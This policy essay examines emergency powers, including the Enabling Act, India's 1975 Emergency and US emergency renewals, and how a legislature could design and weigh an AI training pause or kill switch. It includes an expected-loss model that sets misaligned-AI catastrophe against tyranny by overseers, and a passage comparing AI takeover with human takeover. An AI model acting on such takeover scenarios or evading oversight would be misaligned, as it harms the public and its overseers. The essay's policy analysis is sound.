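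Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. The day after the Reichstag fire of 27 February, President Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights the article allowed him to suspend. The police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament.

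The Enabling Act was set to expire after four years. By then Hitler had banned every other party, and the remaining deputies renewed it. An expiry date doesn't limit emergency powers if the person who holds them also chooses who votes on renewing them.

### India's Emergency

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found that India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had broken election law in 1971. It cancelled her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her stay in office while she appealed. Late on 25 June, as the opposition planned mass protests, she had the president declare an emergency, citing "internal disturbance". Her cabinet learned of it the next morning, after the police had begun arresting her opponents. India was already under an emergency declared during its 1971 war with Pakistan.

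India's constitution required parliament to approve the 1975 emergency declaration within two months, and parliament did. After that the emergency needed no renewal. Indira Gandhi's party amended the constitution to stop courts reviewing the declaration, and parliament postponed the election due in early 1976. That April the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not ask a judge whether their detention was lawful. The government detained more than 100,000 people, censored the press and ran a sterilisation campaign that coerced many men into having the operation.

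In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March and released many of her opponents. Historians disagree about why, but a common explanation is that her advisers told her she would win. Her party lost the election, and she lost her own seat. Her government revoked the Emergency on 21 March, before leaving office. No legal limit had forced her to end it. India recovered because Gandhi, unlike Hitler, had left voters a way to remove her.

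The next parliament amended the constitution again, so that a national emergency now requires war, external aggression or armed rebellion. Two-thirds of those voting in each house must approve it within a month and again every six months, and a simple majority of the lower house can end it. No government has declared a national emergency since. But the Israel Democracy Institute describes how Narendra Modi's government has used other emergency powers, particularly in opposition-governed states.

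### What the statistics show

Two famous cases are too few to show how often emergencies damage democracy. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 5 per cent of democracies eroded in an ordinary year, about 8 per cent would do so under an emergency.

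The study shows that emergencies and democratic decline are associated, but not that one causes the other. A war or an economic collapse could lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy by itself. A leader who already means to dismantle democracy also has a motive to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse. To show that the declaration itself weakens democracy, a study would need to compare pairs of countries in similar trouble where only one declared an emergency.

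Bjørnskov and Voigt studied emergency constitutions and found, to their surprise, that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of a given severity. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. They also found that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency. Neither result proves causation. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals and weaker building codes, which would raise the death toll whatever the constitution allowed.

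Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali checked whether governments obeyed their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, they judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about 13 per cent. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely in autocracies than in democracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report that the second pattern reversed during the pandemic. Unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and better rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Perhaps frightened governments in those countries had more rules to break. The finding is a reason to doubt that a country's good legal record would keep an AI pause within the law.

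### Panic in government

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses the term "stomp reflex" for politicians' tendency to seek more power in a crisis. He counted 32 countries that used their armed forces or military ordnance to enforce pandemic rules (Kemp 2021, *The 'Stomp Reflex'*). Disaster researchers have long found that ordinary people rarely panic in emergencies and mostly help one another. Some of these researchers think officials are more prone to panic because they expect disorder and fear losing control.

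If Kemp is right, the worst time to decide how long an AI pause should last is the week after a frightening incident, which is also when a legislature is most likely to grant the power. His argument doesn't show that every alarm is false, though. Some dangers call for a fast response, and a government that waited for calm could act too late.

Defenders of emergency powers can reply that most emergencies end without lasting harm. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and few became dictatorships as a result. President George W. Bush declared a limited emergency over wage rules after Hurricane Katrina and revoked it within two months. The American COVID-19 emergency ended in April 2023, after three years.

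The reply is largely right, but it supports a pause authority less than it seems to. When a flood or an epidemic ends, everybody can see that the reason for the emergency has gone. Nobody can watch the danger from advanced AI recede in the same way. In that respect it is more like terrorism, where officials can always say that an attack remains possible. An emergency can also be lawful and still do harm, since Hindenburg signed the Reichstag fire decree under a power the constitution gave him.

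### Internet shutdowns

Government internet shutdowns are the closest technical parallel to an AI halt. A ministry typically orders telecom companies to cut off mobile data, block particular platforms or disconnect a whole region, and the companies obey because they need their licences.

The campaign group Access Now counted 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (*Rising repression meets global resistance*). They affected 52 countries, compared with 28 in 2016. Seven countries, including the United States, were on the list for the first time. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns, in 33 countries, were still running when 2026 began.

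Conflict was the most common trigger for internet shutdowns in 2025, for the third year in a row, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). Governments usually cite national security or public order. Access Now links widespread disruptions in Russia to alleged drone threats and major political events. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, says governments increasingly cut access during protests and elections, when people most need to communicate (UN Geneva, 2026).

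The totals give a two-hour local outage the same weight as a national blackout lasting months, and some of the rise may come from better monitoring. Some shutdowns may also have had a good reason, since drones can navigate by mobile networks. But the trend suggests that once officials can shut down networks and are used to doing it, they find more occasions to do so. An order to stop training new AI models would silence far fewer people than a blackout, though cutting off existing models would come closer, because people increasingly use them to find information and organise.

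### How renewal became routine in the United States

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Little recounts on History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, emergencies expired after a year unless the president renewed them, and Congress could end one by a vote of both houses that the president couldn't veto.

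The Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in the immigration case *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress may not bypass the president's veto in this way. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes two-thirds of both houses, so he can keep one going with the support of 34 senators. Both houses voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency, but President Biden signed that resolution.

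The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those 47 were more than a decade old. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. In August, Trump declared another over the security of the electricity grid (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). That brings the number in force to about 48, matching the figure in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The status of a few older declarations is unclear, so the number could be slightly higher.

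Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. But they show that a yearly deadline achieves little when the president can meet it alone. In 2024 President Biden renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because "the terrorist threat continues" (notice reprinted in Counsel Stack, *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*). Trump gave the same reason in the same words when he extended it for a 25th year in September 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). One of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because its renewal came late.

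Emergency declarations can also take the place of ordinary laws. In 2001 President Bush declared an emergency to keep export-control regulations in force after Congress let the statute authorizing them expire. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, yet President Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order against Anthropic relied on the same body of regulations.

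*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that judges often refuse to decide whether an emergency is real, and that declaring one is the only meaningful condition for using nearly 100 legal provisions. But judges have enforced statutory limits on what the president may do. The Supreme Court struck down both Biden's cancellation of student loans and Trump's global tariffs for exceeding such limits. Courts could therefore police a pause law more easily if it stated exactly which training runs officials could stop, and what evidence they needed, than if it only required them to declare an emergency.

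### Votes that get harder to win

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known remedy for routine renewal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Under his proposal, the president could act alone for only a week or two after a terrorist attack. The legislature would then have to approve the emergency, and each extension would last two months and need a larger majority than the one before. The table applies his thresholds to the House of Representatives, assuming all 435 members vote.

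| Period | Share of votes needed | Votes in the House | Members who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | More than half | 218 | 218 |
| Months three and four | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Months five and six | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 88 |

Ackerman's plan reverses the American rule. A president who has vetoed a resolution to end an emergency can now keep it going with the support of just over a third of one house. Under the plan, he would soon need four-fifths of the legislature. His own party could rarely supply that many votes, so he would have to persuade his opponents that the danger was still real. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that they had the information to judge the danger for themselves.

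South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which lets Parliament first extend an emergency by a simple majority but requires 60 per cent for any later extension. A more recent American proposal, by law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver, combines short deadlines with congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

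A government can evade any of these deadlines by letting an emergency expire and declaring a new one. Hindenburg did something similar in 1930 when he reissued the decree that the Reichstag had revoked. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, but The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, points out that a cynical government could reissue them every week even after losing the vote. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján show in *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)* that Hungary's government kept its "state of danger" going from 2020 through repeated declarations, until the exceptional measure became normal. A pause law would need to forbid a second declaration based on the same facts.

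### A pause that has to last for years

Ackerman designed his plan for the aftermath of a terrorist attack, when the main need is to prevent a second one. An AI pause might have to last much longer. Under his thresholds, a three-year pause would need 18 votes, 15 of them requiring an 80 per cent majority. If each of those 15 had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all would pass is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. The two-decade halt that Miotti and colleagues want would need 117 votes with an 80 per cent majority in Congress.

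The rising threshold also lets a small minority end a justified pause. If it applied in both houses, an AI company that wanted to resume training would need to win over only 21 senators. And other countries would be reluctant to close their own projects for years in return for an American promise that might lapse in two months.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its shutdown powers, which avoids these problems but leaves the president to decide when the danger has passed. Supporters of a long pause can't resolve this conflict with a compromise deadline. If the danger is what they believe it to be, a deadline short enough to stop a dishonest president from holding on to the power would probably expire before the danger had passed.

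Splitting the power in two would ease the conflict. Officials could order an emergency halt for a few weeks, and any extension would have to meet Ackerman's thresholds. Meanwhile, Congress could debate an ordinary law imposing a longer pause for a fixed term of, say, two years, and the president couldn't extend that term alone. The law would pass or fail on the usual majorities, so a small minority couldn't end the pause halfway through. Congress would also be voting after the initial alarm had faded.

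Legislators might still renew such a law out of habit, but fixed terms have sometimes worked. In 2001 Congress gave an expiry date to the surveillance clause behind the National Security Agency's phone-records programme. The deadlines kept forcing Congress to return to the clause, which it renewed several times, narrowed in 2015 and let lapse only in 2020.

The law should also specify what happens when a pause expires. New frontier training runs take months, so Congress would have time to reconsider before one finished. But a company could immediately start selling an unreleased model that it had trained before the pause. If the ban on releases lasted 60 days longer than the ban on training, officials would have time to test such models. The extra 60 days would have to end automatically, without anyone's approval.

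## How should misalignment risk be weighed against abuse of oversight?

A longer pause protects people from a dangerous AI system for longer, but it also gives officials the power to enforce it for longer. Kill switches, registers and licences involve a similar trade-off, because a control that can stop more AI activity also gives a dishonest overseer more power. Simple arithmetic can show which assumptions the comparison between these dangers depends on, but it can't settle which danger is greater.

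### A simple model

Suppose a legislature is considering a control and cares about only two outcomes: an AI catastrophe and a tyranny that lasts for many centuries. The control lowers the expected loss (the chance of each outcome multiplied by how bad it is) if

*m*[(1 − *q*)*r* + *qs*] > *qaL*.

- *m* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the control.
- *r* is the share of that risk the control removes if the overseer is honest.
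- *s* is the share it removes if the overseer is abusive.
- *q* is the chance that the overseer is abusive or becomes so.
- *a* is the extra chance of lasting tyranny that the control creates if the overseer is abusive.
- *L* is how bad lasting tyranny is compared with the AI catastrophe. If they are equally bad, *L* is 1.

The left side is how much the control reduces the risk of AI catastrophe, averaged over honest and abusive overseers, and the right side is the harm the control adds through tyranny.

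The values *r* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2, *a* = 0.1 and *L* = 1 are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. With these values, if an abusive overseer gives no protection against rogue AI (*s* = 0), the control removes 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, of *m*. It also adds a 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, chance of lasting tyranny, so it is worth having when *m* exceeds 5 per cent.

An abusive ruler might still stop rogue AI, because it could kill him too. If he did this as well as an honest overseer would (*s* = 0.5), the threshold would fall only slightly, to 4 per cent. With these numbers, it therefore matters little whether a shared danger makes bad governments use the controls properly.

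It matters more if the ruler exempts his own project and races ahead. If that doubles the risk of an AI catastrophe, *s* is −1 and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If it triples the risk, *s* is −2 and the harm under an abusive overseer cancels the benefit under an honest one, so the control isn't worth having however large *m* is.

The table changes one number at a time, starting from the case where *s* = 0.

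| Change | *m* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| An honest overseer removes most of the risk (*r* = 0.9) | 2.8% |
| The overseer is twice as likely to be abusive (*q* = 0.4) | 13.3% |
| The control adds little to a tyrant's staying power (*a* = 0.01) | 0.5% |
| Lasting tyranny is twice as bad as the AI catastrophe (*L* = 2) | 10% |
| Lasting tyranny is a tenth as bad (*L* = 0.1) | 0.5% |

Doubling *q* more than doubles the threshold because it also makes an honest overseer less likely.

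### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, according to MichaelA's blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. In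 a contest essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6 per cent that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe.

Of these central estimates, only Ord's is above the 5 per cent threshold. But his covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, while the tournament figures cover only extinction. His estimate also takes into account the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the danger. If those efforts include the control in question, his *m* should be higher than 10 per cent.

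MichaelA also points out that Ord's "unaligned AI" may include systems that faithfully obey a power-hungry person. If it does, part of Ord's 10 per cent is a risk of human tyranny and shouldn't count towards *m*.

Yudkowsky and Soares put *m* close to 1 if anyone builds superintelligence. If *m* is 95 per cent, the control in the first example would remove 38 percentage points of risk. It would add only 20 points, even if every abusive overseer used it to create a lasting tyranny. Someone who shares their view could therefore be far too optimistic about governments and still be right to want the control, unless lasting tyranny is much worse than extinction.

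### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

Ord's published table has no separate figure for tyranny. He gives about 1 in 50 for a group of human-made risks that includes dystopia, nanotechnology, hostile aliens and microbes brought back from other planets, so his figure for dystopia alone must be lower.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible over roughly the next century, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 0.3 per cent.

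These estimates are of the total risk, but the input to the model is the extra risk a control creates. Suppose a control halves *m* whoever runs it, but also doubles the 0.3 per cent risk of tyranny. It would be worth having if *m* exceeded about 0.6 per cent. The control would pass this test on the median expert's estimate of *m* in the tournament, but not on the median superforecaster's.

Caplan lowers his 5 per cent estimate for a thousand-year totalitarian world government to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. These figures already include the chance that the rulers are abusive, so they replace *q* and *a* together. On his figures, a control that halved *m* and left every country independent would be worth having if *m* exceeded 0.2 per cent. If the control required a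 single world government, *m* would have to exceed about 50 per cent.

One reason for such a large gap, according to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, is that people harmed by a world government couldn't escape it by moving abroad.

Caplan's figures cover a much longer period than the estimates of *m*. They also don't isolate the effect of a peaceful merger, because an already totalitarian regime might reduce the number of countries to one by conquering the rest. Still, the difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent is much greater than the difference between Ord's estimate and the median superforecaster's. Whether a control leaves independent states in place may therefore matter more than which of those two estimates of AI risk is right.

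### Comparing extinction with lasting tyranny

*L* depends on how good or bad the world would be under a lasting tyranny. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0. If life under the tyranny is worth something, say 30, the tyranny loses 70 of the 100 and *L* is 0.7. If life is so miserable that it would be better if nobody existed, say −50, *L* is 1.5. With the other numbers from the first example, the threshold for *m* would be 3.5 per cent if *L* is 0.7 and 7.5 per cent if *L* is 1.5.

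80,000 Hours says being trapped in such a regime with little hope of recovery could be as bad as extinction, or worse. Ord counts both as existential catastrophes, but that does not make them equally bad. People who care mainly about those alive today would probably choose an *L* below 1, since most people would rather live under a dictatorship than die.

An AI catastrophe might also leave people alive, or leave behind AI systems that do something of value. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than takeover by a person or small group. He argues that developers train AI to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Anyone willing to seize the world would probably be unusually ruthless and might be sadistic or vengeful. If an AI takeover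 left a world worth 40 and a human takeover left one worth 10, the losses would be 60 and 90, and *L* would be 1.5.

Davidson also gives reasons to doubt this. An AI takeover would suggest that training the AI to be kind had failed. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting work done, and might fill the future with things people don't value. A human ruler would probably at least care about friendship and pleasure, and would have less reason to mistreat people once his power was secure. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had already concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

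The dispute over *L* is partly a dispute about misalignment. Someone who expects the training to fail badly has reason to choose a high *m* and also a low *L*, because the resulting AI would probably create little that people value. Someone who expects the training mostly to work would choose a low *m* and a higher *L*. In each case, both choices push the answer in the same direction, which helps explain why thoughtful people disagree so much.

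### Narrow and broad controls

The table compares two controls with the same *q* (0.2), *L* (1) and *s* (0). The narrow one is a kill switch for individual models, with court review. It removes 20 per cent of the risk under an honest overseer and has an *a* of 0.01. The broad one is a permanent world authority over AI development, which removes 80 per cent but has an *a* of 0.3. The figures are net reductions in expected loss, in percentage points, and a minus sign means the control does more harm than good.

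| *m* | Narrow control | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | −0.1 | −5.8 |
| 3% | 0.3 | −4.1 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 6.8 |

The broad control is better than nothing once *m* passes about 9.4 per cent, but the narrow one remains better than the broad one until *m* reaches about 12 per cent. Supporters of a broad control therefore have to show that it is better than both doing nothing and the narrower alternatives.

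*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a similar point about using mass surveillance to stop a man-made pandemic. Surveillance helps only if the government uses it for that purpose and doesn't do more harm with it afterwards, and the essay describes both as unlikely under any familiar form of government. Good vaccines or protective equipment might stop such a pandemic without surveillance.

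But a narrow control can become a broad one. If the kill switch had a one-in-ten chance of growing into the world authority, its small gain at an *m* of 3 per cent would become a loss of about 0.2 points. At an *m* of 10 per cent, it would still produce a gain of about 1.3 points. This risk is therefore a stronger objection for people who think AI catastrophe is unlikely.

### What the model leaves out

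The model treats its inputs as independent, but several are likely to rise together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken voting and other ways people control their governments. AI progress that raises *m* could therefore also raise *q*.

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, with *m* at 9 per cent and *q* at 0.3 if it advances quickly, and 1 per cent and 0.1 if it advances slowly. The averages are 5 per cent and 0.2, the break-even point in the first example. But here the control removes only 1.8 points of risk while still adding 2, because the overseer is most likely to be abusive when misalignment risk is highest. If quick progress also makes tyranny easier to sustain, so that *a* is 0.15 when progress is quick and 0.05 when it is slow, the control adds 2.5 points.

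One control can also change *q* for another. A president who gains the power to license developers could use it to reward companies that help him, and they might then help him misuse an existing kill switch. If this raised the kill switch's *q* from 0.2 to 0.4, its threshold would rise from 5 to 13.3 per cent, as in the first table. A legislature that assessed only the licensing law would miss this increase. An independent inspector could instead lower the kill switch's *q*.

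Timing also matters, because some decisions rule out later ones. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that *m* is 20 per cent and a four-in-five chance that it is 0.5 per cent. The average is 4.4 per cent, so a legislature that had to decide permanently now would reject the control in the first example. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would adopt the control only if *m* were 20 per cent, for an average gain of 1.2 points. But waiting works only if the warning comes before the catastrophe and officials can still build the control in time. Adopting a control now also leaves some choice open if a later government can dismantle it.

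Finally, the model omits tyrannies that end, although the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. It also omits the possibility that an honest overseer would prevent a tyranny, for example by using remote shutdown technology to keep dangerous AI from a dictator, as 80,000 Hours suggests. If honest use of the control prevented a lasting tyranny 1 per cent of the time, the first threshold would fall from 5 to 3 per cent.

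### Can such weak estimates guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate how often large asteroids strike from how often small ones do. Human extinction by AI has no similar history and no established theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as guesses.

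They add that a forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows them too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to study or forecast its dangers, which could push the estimates up.

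They also object that limits on AI development are illegitimate, because they think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to reject such limits and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. A legislature that rejects a control is also making a judgement about *m*, even if it never states a number. The critics of central control also rely on guesses about *a*, which have no better track record than guesses about *m*.

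The objection shows that the model's results should not be treated as precise. No legislature should reject a control because *m* is calculated at 4.4 per cent and the threshold at 5. But a threshold can still be useful when *m* is uncertain, because legislators need to judge only whether *m* is likely to be above it. In the example, the broad control ranges from a large loss to a large gain across the published estimates and somewhat beyond, while the narrow one never loses much. Weak estimates are therefore a reason to start with narrow controls, though this would mean missing a large gain if *m* were really 20 per cent.

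Better methods could improve the estimates somewhat. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers estimate existential risks, finds no single best method and criticizes how often people cite poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist. It recommends wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own.

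Governments can learn more about *q* and *r* than about *m*. The finding that about 13 per cent of emergency declarations were unlawful is a rough starting point for *q*, and realistic drills could show how much an honest overseer could stop. Governments can also reduce *q* without agreeing on *m*. In the first example, halving *q* to 0.1 would lower the threshold from 5 per cent to about 2.2 per cent, low enough for the median expert in the tournament to accept the control.

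## What would make an authority over frontier AI legitimate?

An overseer can be honest and competent, and so do well in the calculation above, without having any right to give orders. Public alarm doesn't give an overseer that right. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, but people who share that fear can disagree about who may act on it. Two philosophical accounts of legitimacy explain where the right might come from.

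### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out his "service conception" of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, an authority exists to help people do what they already have good reason to do. It has authority over someone if she would act on those reasons better by following its orders than by relying on her own judgement.

Suppose a hospital manager must decide whether to let an AI agent order drugs for patients. If she judges such systems correctly 70 per cent of the time and a regulator is right 95 per cent of the time, she will protect patients better by obeying the regulator, even when she disagrees with it. She should also stop weighing her own doubts against each ruling, because the regulator has already considered the same risks. If she overruled it whenever she felt sure, she would be relying on her own judgement again. The regulator must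 decide on grounds that matter to her and her patients, so a ruling meant to help a favoured supplier wouldn't bind her.

This kind of authority varies from person to person. Raz thought a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist about the safety of drugs, so an engineer who understands a model better than the regulator does might owe less deference to the regulator's rulings. She could still have reason to obey an order to halt, because a halt works only if everyone stops together and somebody has to choose the date. Raz later excluded from this authority matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry.

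### A standard for global institutions

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, wrote *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. No world electorate exists to vote for such a body, so they asked for the continuing consent of democratic governments instead, along with three other qualities:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution doesn't persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
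- Comparative benefit: it achieves something that states couldn't achieve without it, and no practicable alternative would do much better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct roughly matches its own stated goals and procedures.

An institution doesn't have to be perfect in these respects, but the better it does, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Because people often disagree about how well an institution is doing, Buchanan and Keohane add conditions for outside scrutiny. The institution must release reliable information in a form outsiders can use, justify its most important decisions, and let people challenge its aims as well as its results. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups can then check its statements against other evidence.

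### An expert regulator that nobody elected

Suppose nine scientists run a national AI safety board and make excellent decisions. They choose their own successors and publish their verdicts without the test results.

On Raz's account, the board has authority over most developers and users on technical questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, even if nobody voted for it. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, extended from global bodies to a national one, the board is not legitimate, because no elected government can withdraw its consent to it and outsiders cannot tell excellent decisions from lucky or corrupt ones.

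Now suppose the board publishes everything and parliament can dismiss it, but it judges models no better than the companies do. On Raz's account, it would have little authority over those companies, except where they need a common rule. Buchanan and Keohane could still accept it as legitimate if the common rule were useful enough and nobody had a much better alternative.

The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objected in 2003 that Raz's account neglects democratic procedure, because it can matter that people had a say even when experts would have decided better. Raz's test is also hard to apply to AI. The hospital manager can compare the regulator's record with her own because drug errors happen often enough to count, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. A board could claim to be right 95 per cent of the time about the risk of extinction, and people would have no way to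 check before obeying. Buchanan and Keohane's demand for scrutiny is therefore the safer guide for the largest powers, while Raz's test is useful for narrow technical rulings whose results people can check.

### Seven conditions

Both accounts can be turned into conditions that an outsider could check. The limits in the last column are proposals, two of them based on existing US law. The Attorney General can start emergency intelligence surveillance but must apply to a court within seven days, and a restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days.

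| Condition | Test | What an emergency may change |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute or treaty names the power, its holder and the people it covers | Nothing |
| Published criteria | Outside experts given the same file can usually predict the decision | Details that would help an attacker stay secret until the developer fixes the flaw, for 90 days at most |
| Reasons given | The decision states the evidence and what would reverse it | A few lines at once, with full reasons within three days |
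| Accuser separate from judge | Those who gather the evidence don't decide the case | One official may do both for seven days |
| Independent review | Somebody the overseer can't dismiss is able to overturn the decision in time to matter | Review may follow the order, but within 14 days |
| Removable officials | An elected body can remove them for stated causes | Nothing |
| Rules that bind the state | Government projects face the same limits and an outside inspector | The inspection may be secret, but the limits stay |

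An emergency order should lapse after 14 days unless a judge has upheld it by then. The judge could extend it once for another 14 days if the evidence was unusually complicated. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this rule a judge would have examined it before it ended. Any order lasting longer than four weeks should need an ordinary decision under all seven conditions or, for a general pause, the votes in the legislature described earlier.

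The conditions apply differently to each power. Applicants usually complain when they are refused a licence, but a wrongly granted licence can go unnoticed, so the overseer should have to give reasons for the licences it grants as well. Monitoring is harder to review because people can't appeal against a search they don't know about, so the reviewer needs the log of searches. For a halt, the speed of the review matters most, because customers may leave for good while they wait.

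The June order shows why published criteria matter, since a company can't comply in advance with a threshold that officials choose afterwards. Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, complains that Washington had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options" between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's similar view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

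### What licensing requires

Licensing depends on its criteria more than any other control does, because a model stays off the market until it meets them. The United States has no general licensing law for AI, and President Trump's June executive order on voluntary testing didn't create one. He had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to the Hoover Institution. A US licensing authority would therefore need a new statute to meet the first condition.

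Several proposals for an authority over frontier AI date from 2023. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. Senators Warren and Graham would have required dominant platforms, which they defined by users and sales, to hold licences.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. They compared each proposal with existing regulation and asked whether the necessary technology existed and whether officials could enforce the rules. They also considered whether a rule might fail to reduce the harm it targets, or reduce it at the expense of another goal, such as competition.

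Licensing criteria are difficult to write because general-purpose models have no single task. A crash test imitates the accidents cars have, but nobody knows all the uses of a new language model when its developer applies for a licence. A good test for dangerous biological knowledge might still miss a model that is dangerous because it can carry out fraud.

Frequent updates are another difficulty, because even a small change can alter how a model behaves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has explored letting manufacturers describe certain future changes in their first application and make them without applying again. Medical devices have narrow uses, though, so it is easier to predict which changes matter. Drug approvals are slower. The median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, down from 2.8 years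 for applications between 1986 and 1992, and researchers suspected that the FDA had saved some of the time by accepting weaker evidence. A developer that updated its model every two weeks would produce about 22 updates during a 10.1-month review.

Licensing can also cover the wrong developers. Guha and colleagues point out that the Warren–Graham test would not have covered OpenAI before ChatGPT made it famous. Developers abroad may ignore the rules. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the same work, adds that establishing a new agency and its standards would take months or years.

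Some of this evidence is dated. Guha and colleagues questioned whether chatbots made biological weapons easier to build by showing that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots tested in an alarming 2023 study. That is weak evidence about the models of 2026. But the administrative problems don't depend on how dangerous the models are, and they could get worse as the models become useful for more tasks.

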